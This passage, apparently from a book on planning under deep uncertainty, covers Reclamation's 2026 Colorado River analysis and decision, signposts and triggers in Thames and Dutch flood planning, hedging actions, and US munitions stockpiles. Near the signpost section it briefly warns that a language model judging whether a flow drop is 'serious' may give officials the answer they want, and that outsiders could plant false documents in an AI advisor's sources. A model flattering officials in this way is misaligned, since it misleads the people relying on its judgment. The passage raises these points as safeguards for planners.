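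More protection for the lakes means larger cuts for the people who use the water. Even large cuts do not always protect Lake Mead. If the river averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year, Lake Mead is below 975 feet in more than half of all months under the two plans that protect Lake Powell best.

The Bureau of Reclamation also expressed the risk in terms of droughts. Under Supply Driven, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if any ten-year drought averages less than 11.9 maf. The worst on record averaged 11.8 maf, so Reclamation concluded that the plan would fail unless the future is wetter than the recent past. The conclusion is reasonable, but the margin is only 0.1 maf, and 11.9 is not a sharp boundary. Reclamation set each threshold so that about 90 percent of the futures above it succeeded, and a plan can still succeed in some of the futures below it. The threshold is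 therefore a better guide to how much water a plan needs to be fairly safe than to when it is certain to fail.

### Judgments inside the method

The percentages depend on which sequences Reclamation chose. About half of the 400 are wetter than the 1988–2024 average of 13.0 maf, and nearly three-quarters are wetter than the 2000–2024 average of 12.4 maf. If the next few decades resemble the last 25 years, most of the plans will probably do worse than their scores. The starting points may also be too high. Reclamation projected them before the winter of 2025–26, which brought the lowest snowpack on record. Two-thirds of the futures start from the middle or high level.

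The Bureau of Reclamation also made the futures drier by removing 996 of the 5,600 original CMIP3 sequences as too wet before picking its 150. It removed a sequence if, for example, its flow averaged 16.47 maf or more over 2027–2056, or reached 26.45 maf in any single year. Reclamation considered such high flows dubious and did not want them to shift the whole collection. The selection program was designed to select unusual sequences, so without this filter it would probably have chosen many of the 996.

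The filter is defensible but not entirely consistent. Reclamation set the limits from three of the other sets but not CMIP5-LOCA, which supplied most of the wettest sequences that remained. Removing wet futures lowers every plan's score for keeping lake levels up. It could also hide problems in wet years, such as water going over Glen Canyon Dam's spillway.

An AI advisor could check how much this matters by putting the 996 sequences back, picking again and rerunning the plans. The ranking for Lake Powell would probably stay the same, since 82 percent is far above 25 percent. For Lake Mead, three plans score between 75 and 80 percent, and a different selection could easily change their order.

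Reclamation also made one set, Drying with Variability, the reference in every vulnerability chart to help readers judge how likely a bad outcome is if the present decline continues. This brings a kind of likelihood back into a method that had left probabilities out. The charts are fair as long as readers remember that this likelihood depends on the decline continuing, but some will mistake the reference set for a forecast.

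The reference set's median flow is 13.4 million acre-feet a year for 2027–2039, 12.7 for the 2040s and 12.1 for 2050–2060. Only the last is below the 2000–2024 average, so the set is not especially dry, despite its name. An advisor could show the same chart with the Stress Test and the 16th-century drought beside it, so readers can see how much their impression depends on the reference.

The 1,200 futures differ only in the river's flow and the starting levels of the lakes. Unlike the 2012 study, the runs did not vary demand. They also did not vary the law or the states' willingness to cooperate, and this last omission turned out to be important.

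### What the software did

Reclamation found its flow thresholds with PRIM, the scenario discovery method that cuts away futures a little at a time. It described PRIM as a machine learning algorithm and wrote its own version, which tried the values from all 1,200 futures as possible thresholds. Reclamation had 15 measures of flow to choose from, such as the driest year or the wettest decade. PRIM can combine several measures, but Reclamation used one at a time so that people could follow the results.

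The public could also run the analysis. In November 2023 Reclamation and the company Virga Labs opened a website with hundreds of ready-made rules for cutting deliveries and releasing water. Visitors could write their own rules, choose goals and see how robust each rule was. By November 2025 the site had 791 registered users, who had created 356 rules.

According to the Bureau of Reclamation, the website played a major role in shaping Maximum Operational Flexibility and helped federal agencies set the goals behind Enhanced Coordination. These two plans protect Lake Powell best, but they also allow the largest cuts, so that protection isn't good evidence that the website improved them.

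Researchers can use search algorithms to generate operating rules as well as to test them. These algorithms try thousands of rules and keep those that no other rule beats on every goal. Reclamation has funded work of this kind on Lake Mead, but it does not explain how it produced the website's ready-made rules. It does not mention a language model in its description of the method.

A language model could have helped with some of the slow work. Reclamation gave six training webinars and held three to six meetings on each of many subjects, from fish to electricity, to agree on what performance was acceptable. An AI advisor could turn a tribe's or a farmer's plain-language proposal into a rule the website can run, then explain the result. The experts and water users would still have to say which lake levels, river temperatures or deliveries they could accept.

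### No deal, and a two-year plan

The Bureau of Reclamation named no preferred plan in January 2026 because it wanted to leave the states room to agree. After a dry winter, the government decided in the spring to release 0.66 to 1.0 million acre-feet from Flaming Gorge, an upstream reservoir, and to cut the year's release from Lake Powell by about 1.5 million acre-feet. The Secretary of the Interior met several times with all seven governors, but they could not agree.

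The Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced a preferred plan on July 31. The Secretary signed it on August 21, just after both lakes reached record lows. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) sets limits for ten years, and the government expects to write new rules within those limits every two years. Reclamation had first proposed fixing the rules for about 20 years. Cuts to the Lower Basin states can reach 3.0 million acre-feet a year, but the framework leaves open who would bear them.

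The first set of rules covers 2027 and 2028. The Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) cuts the Lower Basin's supply by 1.25 maf in each year:

| State | Normal supply (maf a year) | Supply in 2027 and 2028 (maf a year) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2.80 | 2.04 | 27% |
| California | 4.40 | 3.96 | 10% |
| Nevada | 0.30 | 0.25 | 17% |

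This division follows proposals from the three states and depends on their signing further agreements. If they do not sign, the Secretary will divide the same total under existing law. The rules are also meant to keep Lake Powell above 3,510 feet. The government can reduce the lake's yearly release from the usual target of 8.23 maf to 6.0 maf and bring down more water from reservoirs upstream. If the lake still looks likely to fall below 3,500 feet, the government will consult the states and tribes about further measures.

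The cut for 2027 and 2028 is small compared with those in the most robust plans. Enhanced Coordination calls for its full cut of 3.0 maf once the two lakes are 30 percent full or less. They were below that threshold in August, when they held 12.5 maf, about 25 percent of their roughly 50 maf capacity. The government chose to rely more on holding water back in Lake Powell and on being able to change the rules in two years.

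State and local leaders welcomed the certainty but pressed for a lasting agreement among all seven states, according to Western Water's *The Decision* (2026). Two years is a short time for a city or irrigation district deciding whether to build something. The conservation group Western Resource Advocates had earlier objected that Basic Coordination, the draft's plan for operating without a deal, "falls far short" in dry conditions. Reclamation's own figures support the objection, since the plan kept Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in only a quarter of the futures.

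### Who takes the cuts

It is hard to say how much the analysis influenced the decision. The limits resemble parts of the draft. The 3.0 maf ceiling on cuts matches Enhanced Coordination, and the range of releases from Lake Powell, 5.0 to 12.0 maf, combines the lowest figure in Maximum Operational Flexibility with the highest in Supply Driven. Frequent revision also suits a river whose flow nobody can forecast. But when the Department of the Interior explained the decision, it cited the drought, the record low storage, the weakness of the old rules and the lack of agreement. It did not cite robustness scores. With no deal and nearly empty lakes, the government might have chosen short-term rules even without the analysis.

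The clearer gain is that the parties can now argue about how a plan would perform if the river merely repeats the last 20 years, whereas in 2007 a state could defend a plan by pointing to a low probability of trouble. Three of the draft's five plans do badly in that scenario. It is unknown whether this has brought the states any closer together.

The analysis could not settle who should lose water. A farmer in Arizona cares whether the cuts fall on Arizona or California, but lake levels depend on how much water people leave in the lakes. The two versions of Supply Driven divide the cuts differently, yet both keep Lake Powell up in 24 percent of futures. They keep Lake Mead up in 71 and 80 percent of futures, but the Bureau of Reclamation attributes this gap mainly to different assumptions about how users would store the water they save.

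The division between the two basins is just as contentious. Under Enhanced Coordination, the Lower Basin's cuts could reach 3.0 maf a year, while the Upper Basin would contribute at most 0.35 maf of saved water. The parties also disagree about how much water the law requires Glen Canyon Dam to release. More computer runs could show what each state would lose under each position, but the states would still disagree about the law and what is fair.

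Basic Coordination was the only new plan that Reclamation designed to work without new agreements. Parts of the others needed new agreements or legal powers. The best scores depended on the assumption that these would be in place, which the runs never tested. Reclamation disclosed this requirement, but its tables list the scores without it.

An AI advisor could treat agreement among the parties as a yes-or-no uncertainty, like the farmers' willingness to sell their land to the town. If the parties agree, Enhanced Coordination keeps Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in 82 percent of the futures. If they don't, and the government falls back on Basic Coordination, the lake stays above that level in 25 percent of them.

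## Choosing signposts, with evidence from flood planning

The US government plans to rewrite its Colorado River rules every two years, regardless of how the river changes. Planners can also tie a change of plan to a signpost, which they choose in the third step of assumption-based planning. A trigger is the value of the signpost at which planners start an agreed action. For example, the town could use the river's average flow as a signpost and start building a desalination plant once the average drops by a stated amount.

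### What makes a good signpost

Planners should write down which assumption each signpost is for, because otherwise its readings are hard to interpret. One event may still affect several assumptions. Dewar and colleagues point out that signs of a Soviet breakup in 1985 would have weakened assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases and the future of NATO. Most assumptions also need more than one signpost, because they can fail in more than one way. For example, a river gauge may reveal a drier climate, but it can't show that a town upstream plans to take more water.

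A good signpost is also unambiguous, which is hard to achieve in politics. In one of the imagined worlds of Army 21, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Dewar and colleagues thought that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would not clearly show that this had happened. Planners had to judge how many events for or against it would be enough to decide. New weapons were easier to track, because an army usually demonstrates a weapon well before its troops receive it, and the typical delay gives a rough timetable. The anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War still came as a surprise.

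Signposts should be hard to fake, because people sometimes bluff. In the town's case, a farmer who says she will never sell her land may only want a higher price. A signed contract to sell is much better evidence of what she will do.

Finally, a signpost has to come early enough to act on. Dewar and colleagues describe how Royal Dutch/Shell considered building a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field. The project depended on the assumption that gas prices would stay where they had been for nearly ten years. But European countries were limiting their purchases from the Soviet Union to 35 percent of their oil and gas under an informal agreement. Better relations could end that agreement and let in cheap Soviet gas. A fall in the gas price would have been a clear signpost, but it would have come too late if Shell had already built the platform. Shell's planners watched Soviet politics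 instead, because they reckoned that Soviet leaders would need to justify any loosening of control, much as Lenin had justified his New Economic Policy.

### From signpost to trigger

Planners can work out a trigger in six steps:

1. Find the value at which the plan fails.
2. Assume a pace of change and work out when conditions would reach that value.
3. Estimate the lead time of the response, including debate, permits and construction.
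4. Subtract the lead time from the failure date to get the decision date.
5. Work out what the signpost would show on the decision date. This is the trigger.
6. Work out how often the signpost would show the same thing by chance.

Suppose the town has built its reservoir and demand has already grown by 10 percent. The river's flow then starts to fall by one percentage point a year. The reservoir can meet demand despite a fall of up to 12.7 percent, so the plan fails in year 13. A desalination plant takes eight years to build, so the council has to decide by year 5.

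Because flow varies so much from year to year, the AI advisor uses a ten-year average. In year 5 this average covers five normal years and five years with falls of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent:

Average drop = (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 10 = 1.5 percent

A drop of 1.5 percent is tiny compared with the river's normal variation. Suppose yearly flow has a standard deviation of 25 percent and each year is independent of the last. The standard deviation of a ten-year average is then 25 / √10 = 7.9 percent, so even without a trend, the average would be at least 1.5 percent below normal about 42 percent of the time. Real rivers have runs of dry years, which would make false alarms slightly more common.

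The trigger would also miss half of all real declines at that date, because the average is as likely to fall above its expected value as below it. A council member who first thought a decline and a stable river were equally likely should raise her estimate of a decline to only 54 percent once the trigger is met.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, the council would have to wait for an average drop of 13 percent, which would catch only 7 percent of real declines in year 5. To catch 90 percent of them, it would have to build even if the average were 8 percent above normal, and the false alarm rate would be 86 percent.

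The result also depends on the assumed pace of change. If the flow fell by two points a year, the plan would fail in year 7, and the council would need to decide a year before the decline began. No measurement of the river could warn the council that early, so the advisor should repeat the calculation for several rates and say which are too fast for the signpost to give enough warning.

### Getting a clearer signal

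A shorter lead time lets the council decide later, when the decline is larger. If the plant takes five years to build instead of eight, the decision falls in year 8, the average drop is 3.6 percent, and the false alarm rate is about 32 percent. The last column of this table shows the effect of also halving the noise in the yearly readings:

| Lead time | Decision year | Average drop | False alarms | False alarms with half the noise |
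|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 5 | 1.5% | 42% | 35% |
| 5 years | 8 | 3.6% | 32% | 18% |
| 3 years | 10 | 5.5% | 24% | 8% |
| 1 year | 12 | 7.5% | 17% | 3% |

In every row, the trigger still misses half of the real declines. The town might shorten the lead time by choosing a site and getting permits in advance, if it is willing to pay for them.

Analysts can reduce noise by removing variation whose cause they know. For example, they could adjust each year's flow for rainfall. This would help if the suspected cause of the decline is hotter summers, but if the cause is less rain, the adjustment would remove the decline along with the noise.

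Averaging four equally noisy and independent indicators would halve the noise and cut the false alarm rate in year 8 from 32 to 18 percent. But four rivers in one region share weather, and if the correlation between them is 0.8, the rate falls only to 31 percent.

Adding a different kind of signpost may be more useful. A town upstream probably has to apply for a permit and lay pipes before it can take more water. The application arrives years before the river's flow changes, and planners can notice it without statistics. Dewar and colleagues also allow for signposts that planners start watching only after another one appears. The downstream town could wait for an application before it starts checking on the pipes.

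The council may also decide to accept being late. If it waits until year 8 and the plant still takes eight years, desalinated water arrives in year 16. With average flow, the town would be short by 0.4 units in year 13, 1.6 in year 14 and 2.9 in year 15, and by more if those years were dry. Watering bans might cover such shortages, and the council would have three more years of evidence before spending the money. Being late wouldn't be acceptable for a failure that comes all at once, such as a flood.

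### The Thames Estuary

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, closes it when a very high tide or a storm surge could send water over the walls upstream. Walls, embankments and smaller barriers protect the rest of the estuary. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), these defenses protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes.

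The Agency's 2012 plan for the Thames estuary was an early example of adaptation pathways. Planners work out several pathways, or sequences of measures over time, in advance, along with the conditions for switching between them. The plan fixes the required height of the walls at each stage, and the Agency moves the dates as its estimates of sea-level rise change. This lets people who disagree about how fast the sea will rise agree on what to build next.

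The Environment Agency checks ten indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The indicators include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defenses, barrier closures, habitat and attitudes to flood risk. Each informs a particular part of the update. The Agency's regularly updated web page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), lists a 15-year monitoring review from August 2026. The present deadlines came from the ten-year review.

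Sea level was one of the clearest signals in that review, published in 2021. At Southend-on-Sea, near the mouth of the estuary, it rose by about 1.4 millimeters a year from 1911 to 2018, but by 3.6 millimeters a year from 1990 to 2018. River flows were harder to interpret. Over the previous 30 years, 93 percent of the flows the Agency analyzed had increased, but it couldn't tell whether the increases were due to chance or a lasting change. Longer records gave stronger evidence of change in about a third of cases, but weirs and changes in land use may have caused much of that change.

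The Agency needs time between barrier closures for maintenance, and it has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Only three years up to mid-2020 had more than ten closures (24, 20 and 50). A trigger set at 50 closures in a single year would have gone off in 2013–14, although the Agency found no significant upward trend. Closures are also an ambiguous indicator of sea-level rise, because the Agency closes the barrier for river floods too and sometimes as a precaution when its forecasts are uncertain.

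The Agency had predicted future closures from the average height of spring tides, the highest regular tides. The researchers Brand and Haigh describe a newer tool that simulates many possible futures. It accounts for storm surges, tidal cycles, river flow and improvements in forecasting, and gives a range for the number of closures.

Two of the plan's other thresholds are easier to check. The Agency wants at least 98 percent of the fixed defenses to be in their required condition. The share had fallen from 98.6 to 97.5 percent in five years, which may mean the defenses are wearing out faster than expected. The Agency gave priority to repairing those below standard. It also needs every forecast of high tide to be accurate to within 0.2 meters by 2040. Less accurate forecasts would mean more precautionary closures, and the Agency might then have to raise the upstream walls sooner.

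The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the deadlines that changed:

| Work | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline in 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of defenses downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| First raising of defenses upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choosing how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Upgraded or new barrier in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

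The Agency brought the upstream work forward mainly because it adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise. It had also raised its estimate of the current height of spring tides. The measured rise was consistent with the higher projection, but no indicator had crossed a threshold that required the change. Regular reviews helped because they gave the Agency a reason to reconsider its forecasts as well as its measurements.

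The deadline for choosing a barrier moved because the Agency wanted more time for planning and approval, which lengthened the interval between the decision and the finished barrier from 20 years to 30. The Agency also raised the planning time for the downstream defenses from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Planners who monitor sea level but never update their lead times could miss a decision date even if their measurements were perfect.

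In August 2026, officials told the *Financial Times* that the barrier would need replacing between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. The local news site Greenwich Wire (2026) attributes the earlier date to the gates being used more often than the Agency had expected. This is consistent with the 2021 review, since a noisy record can hide a real increase for years. If a replacement still takes 30 years from decision to operation, the decision date moves from 2040 to between 2020 and 2030. The Agency may therefore have to decide very soon or find a faster way to build.

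The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options, four of them with similar balances of costs and benefits. The Agency is trying to keep its options open, so it needs rights to the land for all of them until it chooses.

### The Dutch coast

The Dutch Delta Programme plans the country's flood protection and freshwater supply, and reviews its course every six years. It too has used adaptation pathways. The ENW's *Tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026), advice from a network of flood-safety experts, explains that the pathways had so many possible end states and routes that the overall picture became too complex. The programme's researchers recently replaced them with simpler timelines, which show when each problem is likely to arise and what has to happen before anyone can solve it.

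*Zeespiegelstijging en Nederland* (2026), the final report of the six-year government research program Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging, links problems to how far the sea has risen. A half-meter rise could come by 2070 if the sea rises quickly or by 2100 if it rises slowly, and a one-meter rise could come in 2100 or 2200. Because the timing of a one-meter rise could vary by a century, it makes more sense to prepare for a height than for a date.

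The ENW welcomed the timelines but found they did not systematically show what would happen if the sea rose faster. It also thought preparation time might matter more than the time needed to carry out a strategy, because changing the national strategy requires a public debate. Lead times that count only engineering work will therefore be too short.

According to the timelines, the Wadden Sea, a shallow area of tidal flats in the northern Netherlands, could keep up with sea-level rise of less than 20 to 30 millimeters a year. The ENW replied that, in the study it knew of, the flats already fell behind at about 4 millimeters a year. The sea on the Dutch coast now rises by about 3 millimeters a year, so the trigger is either far away or quite near, depending on what counts as failure. An AI advisor should list the exact definition and source of every threshold beside the number.

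Dutch researchers also had difficulty showing that the sea was rising faster. It rose by about 1.8 millimeters a year over the century from 1890. Over the last 30 years it has risen by 2.9 millimeters a year according to the Kennisprogramma's text, or 3.1 according to one of its graphs. The lower figure amounts to an extra 3.3 centimeters in 30 years, which is easy to miss because wind and tides also change the yearly average. The research institute Deltares found the acceleration after correcting for both, and a team at Delft University of Technology independently reached the same conclusion.

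Keizer and colleagues (2022), whom the Kennisprogramma cites, date the start of the acceleration to the 1960s. Researchers agreed on it only recently, so a trigger that required scientific consensus would have gone off about half a century late. The Kennisprogramma concludes that waiting for certainty is pointless and recommends having plans ready. It notes that the Netherlands finished its first new dams within seven years of the 1953 flood, partly because people had already developed ideas for them.

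Gauges don't measure every signpost. The Delta Programme has a signal group, a panel of experts who look for developments that might affect its plans. An evaluation published by the Deltaprogramma (2022) recommended giving the group more visibility, more capacity and a clearer mandate. It also recommended that the group watch for physical and social changes and leave progress reports to others. By the time of its 2024 advice, the group had permanently widened its scope beyond the natural sciences and added members from the national institutes for social research and public health (Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma, 2024). The group listed signals such as climate tipping points, trends in river flow and the risks of publishing climate information about individual houses.

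### What an AI advisor can add

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of how well language models choose signposts, or of whether a model that monitors them gives useful warning. The argument for using a model is that much of the work is reading, which people often don't have time to do.

An AI advisor can start by drafting signposts. For each event that could break an assumption, it asks what people would see first, what else could produce the same sign, and who might gain from faking it. For the town's six assumptions, the draft might look like this:

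| Assumption | Signpost | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Demand will grow by 10 percent | Building permits for homes and factories | The owner may never build |
| The river's flow will fall by no more than 10 percent | Ten-year average flow, and permit applications upstream | A few dry years can look like a trend |
| The town will keep its right to fill the reservoir | A bill that reserves more water for fish | Most bills may fail |
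| The present supply will be enough until 2035 | The reservoir's level at the end of summer | One dry summer proves little |
| Customers will buy enough water at the new price | Water sold per household after the first price rise | People also use less in a wet summer |
| The farmers will sell their land | Signed contracts to sell | A refusal may be a bargaining move |

People who know the place should add their own signposts before they see this list, for the same reason they should write their own list of assumptions.

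The next job is to watch the signposts. An ordinary program can read a river gauge and calculate an average, so a language model adds little there. It is more useful for monitoring permit applications, draft laws, court cases and the minutes of councils upstream, which nobody in a small town reads every week. For each relevant item, the advisor should quote the passage, give its date, name the assumption and state whether the item makes that assumption more or less likely to fail. Planners then have the tally of evidence for and against that Dewar and colleagues thought political signposts needed, and can judge whether it is enough.

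The trigger should be written in code, with a threshold the council has agreed in advance. A language model asked to judge whether a drop in flow is "serious" may give the answer officials want. If the council later changes the threshold, the advisor should record the old value, the new one and the reason.

### False alarms and neglected monitoring

An advisor that watches more signposts will raise more false alarms. If 20 independent signposts each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Officials who get a false alarm most years will probably start to ignore all alarms.

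Waiting for two signposts to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. Suppose two independent signposts each have the 32 percent false alarm rate and 50 percent detection rate from the year 8 example. Both will give a false alarm about 10 percent of the time, but both will detect a real decline only 25 percent of the time. It is usually better to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal might lead only to a closer look at the data, while a decision to build should require much stronger evidence.

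Monitoring can also lapse without anyone deciding to stop it. The Environment Agency had to cancel its survey of public attitudes to flood risk during the coronavirus pandemic, leaving a gap in one of its ten indicators. Planners often depend on others for information. Dewar and colleagues noted that intelligence agencies were better placed than the Army's planners to watch foreign weapons, and advised planners to decide early who would watch each signpost.

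Automated monitoring can fail in a way that is harder to notice. If the county redesigns its website and the advisor can no longer find new permit applications, it may report none for years, and the council will take this as good news. The advisor should therefore report on a fixed schedule even when nothing has changed, and give the date of the last successful reading from each source. Someone can test the advisor by adding a fictitious application to its sources and checking that the right official gets the warning. Outsiders can also plant false documents, so a person should confirm any important item with the office that issued it.

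The council should also put the decision date on its calendar. In the town's example, the trigger misses half of real declines in year 5, so a signpost that hasn't triggered is poor evidence that the river is stable. The council should meet that year whatever the average is, and decide whether it can still wait.

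## Shaping and hedging actions, with evidence from defense planning

A warning that the river is falling helps the town only if the council can act on it. The last two steps of assumption-based planning are to identify shaping actions, which influence whether an assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar and colleagues illustrate hedging with a picnic. The hosts can't stop the rain, but they can clear a space indoors, decide who will carry what, and put the barbecue under the eaves. They have to do all of this before it rains, but they can wait until it does to carry the table indoors.

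### Finding shaping actions

Planners start from an assumption and an event that could break it. They decide whether they would welcome the failure, work out how much control they have over the event, and look for actions that use that control.

An Army 21 workshop did this for four imagined worlds. In each world, one of the Army's assumptions had failed. In one, other countries had learned to defeat American long-range weapons. The Army had some control over this through its research budget, so the main shaping action was to fund research on defeating the likely countermeasures to stealth and precision guidance. Dewar and colleagues thought this research should start immediately, because starting after the first countermeasures appear is generally too late.

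In another world, the Army no longer played a leading part in keeping the peace abroad. The participants struggled to find shaping actions because the Army controlled little in that world. They also had to agree whether each world would be good for the Army, which was not always easy. They decided this one was better than the present, so they looked for ways to bring it about.

Royal Dutch/Shell assumed that oil prices would stay high. A collapse would hit all oil companies about equally, so Shell began research on a cleaner, high-performance gasoline that it could sell for more than its rivals' fuel. Dewar and colleagues call this a shaping action, but it could equally be a hedge, since better gasoline would not stop the price of oil from falling. The label matters less than whether the action would still be useful if the assumption failed anyway. Shell's gasoline would still have been useful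 after a collapse, whereas money spent trying to keep oil prices high would have been lost.

### Finding hedging actions

Hedging takes more work, because planners have to make a new plan for a world in which the assumption has failed:

1. They treat the failure as certain, even if it is only plausible.
2. They describe the world in which it has happened.
3. They work out several ways the organization could respond.
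4. They pick out the parts of each response that must start today for it to remain possible. These are the hedging actions.

The description needs only enough detail for the decision at hand. Engineers trying to restore the Army's long-range weapons have to know how an enemy defeated the weapons, but officers rewriting the Army's way of fighting can assume that they no longer work.

In the workshop's scenario where the United States had no leading role abroad, the United Nations called on the US Navy and Air Force but used regional armies on land. The participants divided the US Army into a combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for domestic assistance and training, and a group of active-duty soldiers to train the reserves. Officers would rotate among the three. The participants designed this army first, then asked what today's Army should do to prepare for it.

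Shell's planners did the same for a world in which cheap Soviet gas reached Europe and oil prices fell. They made an extra effort to cut the cost of the Troll gas platform. Unlike its competitors, Shell avoided overinvesting in new oil fields and buying oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. It had also begun designing an oil trading system, which usually takes years, and had it running by the time the price collapsed.

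Dewar and colleagues took this account from a book by the strategist Peter Schwartz. It shows that a hedge can be a decision not to buy something, but it is a success story chosen after the event, so it can't show how often hedging works.

The town's six assumptions might lead to these actions:

| Assumption | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|
| Demand will grow by 10 percent | Charge heavy users more | Build the dam so that a later council can raise it |
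| The river's flow will fall by no more than 10 percent | Agree on limits with the town upstream | Buy a site and permits for a desalination plant |
| The town will keep its right to fill the reservoir | Seek an exemption from the fish bill | Pay for an option on another owner's water rights |
| The present supply will be enough until 2035 | Repair leaking pipes | Lay a pipe to a neighboring town |
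| Customers will buy enough water at the new price | Raise the price gradually | Borrow on terms that allow slower repayment |
| The farmers will sell their land | Offer other land in exchange | Survey a second reservoir site |

The agreement with the upstream town covers only one of the two ways the river assumption could fail. The other is a drier climate, which the council cannot control and can only hedge against.

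### Which actions have to start now

Few organizations have the resources to take every action on such a list immediately. Dewar and colleagues sort the actions by warning time. If signposts will warn of a failure, planners ask whether the warning will come early enough for the action to take effect. If there will be no warning, they ask whether the action would still help if it began after the failure. If the answer is yes, the action can wait. Otherwise, planners should consider taking it now.

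The survey of a second reservoir site can probably wait until a farmer refuses to sell, provided the survey takes only a few months. Preparing for desalination is more urgent, because the plant takes eight years to build and clear warning signs are unlikely to appear in the river that early.

### The break-even probability

Buying the site and permits now would cost the town $20 million and cut the plant's lead time from eight years to five. The council could then wait until year 8 for better evidence about the river and still open the plant just in time. If it waits that long without buying them, the plant will open three years late and the town will spend $45 million on emergency water.

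Let p be the chance that the town will need the plant. Without the hedge, the expected cost of being late is p × $45 million. With it, the town pays $20 million whatever happens. The two costs are equal when

p = 20 / 45 = 0.44

The hedge therefore pays if the chance of needing the plant is above 44 percent.

Deciding whether p is above or below 44 percent is much easier than estimating p, which would require a model of the river that everyone trusts. Three hydrologists who put p at 50, 65 and 90 percent disagree widely, but all of them have reason to buy the site. A mistake close to the break-even point also costs little. If the true chance is 40 percent, the town spends $20 million on the hedge and saves an expected $18 million, an average loss of $2 million. The method helps less if one hydrologist says 20 percent and another says 70, though the council then knows which disagreement it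 has to settle.

The break-even point can also show whether a signpost is worth waiting for. In the earlier trigger calculation, a council member who began at 50 percent would move to 54 if the river's average had dropped far enough by year 5, and to about 46 if it hadn't. Both figures are above the break-even point of 44 percent, so the reading can't change her decision about the site and she has no reason to wait for it.

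The answer depends on how much being late would cost. The break-even point would be 67 percent at $30 million and 22 percent at $90 million. The $45 million figure is based on the assumption of dry years. If being late cost less than $20 million in wetter years, the hedge would lose money even if the town were certain to need the plant.

The calculation also treats the $20 million as an extra cost in every future, but a town that builds the plant will have to buy a site and permits anyway. Counting that later purchase at the same price, and ignoring interest, lowers the break-even point to 20 / 65, or 31 percent. An AI advisor should show both figures, because if the estimated probability is between 31 and 44 percent, the choice depends on whether the later purchase is counted. A town that could not raise $45 million in an emergency might reasonably buy the site at an even lower probability,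 as homeowners do when they pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

### Several hedges and one budget

When the list is long, Dewar and colleagues suggest comparing the cost of planning a response with the risk it addresses, and starting where the ratio is lowest. The rest can wait for a later planning cycle. They also advise planners to consider one failed assumption at a time. Six assumptions can fail in 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, and few organizations could work out a thoughtful response to each. They make an exception for combinations that clearly need special treatment, such as faster growth in the town together with lower river flow.

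Hedges can overlap even when planners treat the failures they cover as separate. The pipe to a neighboring town is meant to cover a shortage before 2035, but it could also carry emergency water if the desalination plant opened late. If that reduced the cost of a late opening from $45 million to $25 million, the break-even point for buying the site would rise from 44 to 80 percent. A council that judged the two hedges separately might buy both when it needed only the pipe. An advisor should therefore test hedges in packages and run each package through the same futures.

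### RAND's study of the munitions mix

The Pentagon faces a much larger version of this problem when it decides which bombs and missiles to stock. *Estimating Conventional Munitions Requirements* (Kassing, Crawford and colleagues, 1991) urged planners to deal with uncertainties they largely ignored and to examine limits on resupply. In a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, Loeb (2005) found that planners still predicted demand for precision-guided weapons from a few specific scenarios. Because cost was not an integral part of the process, they could not readily see what they gave up by choosing one mix of weapons over another.

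Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied robust decision making to choosing a mix of air-launched weapons. They placed a fast model that assigns weapons to targets inside a program that generated many thousands of possible futures, each a series of military campaigns over twenty years. They then tested alternative mixes against these futures to see where each mix failed.

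Their robust strategy depended on both the weapons mix and the rules for replacing weapons after each campaign. The effect of those rules appears only over a series of wars. For example, suppose two air forces each start with 1,000 missiles and fire 600 in a first war. If one then buys 50 a year and the other buys 150, four years later they have 600 and 1,000. A planner who compared only their opening stocks would miss this difference.

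Lempert's team also examined how a strategy called Big+Deter-Mixed performed in one moderate and one extreme scenario, and suggested paying more attention to purchase rules in future. The study was a proof of concept, so it is more useful for identifying restocking as a load-bearing part of the plan than for deciding what the Pentagon should buy now.

### What recent wars have shown about stockpiles

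After the Cold War, the United States prepared for two regional wars, with Iraq and North Korea as the notional enemies. According to *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, planners expected these wars to be fairly short and to need far fewer munitions than a war with the Soviet Union. In 1993 the deputy defense secretary told arms companies to merge or diversify. The number of main aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to 5, and the remaining firms organized their factories for efficient peacetime production, with little spare capacity.

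The war in Ukraine disproved the assumption that such factories would be enough. CSIS (2025) reported that in 2022 the United States made only slightly more 155-millimeter artillery shells in a month than Ukraine fired in a day. Russia had kept a system for expanding wartime production, but it too ran short and turned to North Korea and Iran.

The 2026 war with Iran reduced stocks of more advanced weapons. *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John, 2026) reports that the United States used $24 billion worth of major munitions in seven weeks, and that replacing them could take up to four years. CSIS estimates that about half of the original stock of Patriot and THAAD interceptors and a third of the Tomahawk cruise missiles are gone. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression* cites Pentagon officials who put the Tomahawk loss at about half.

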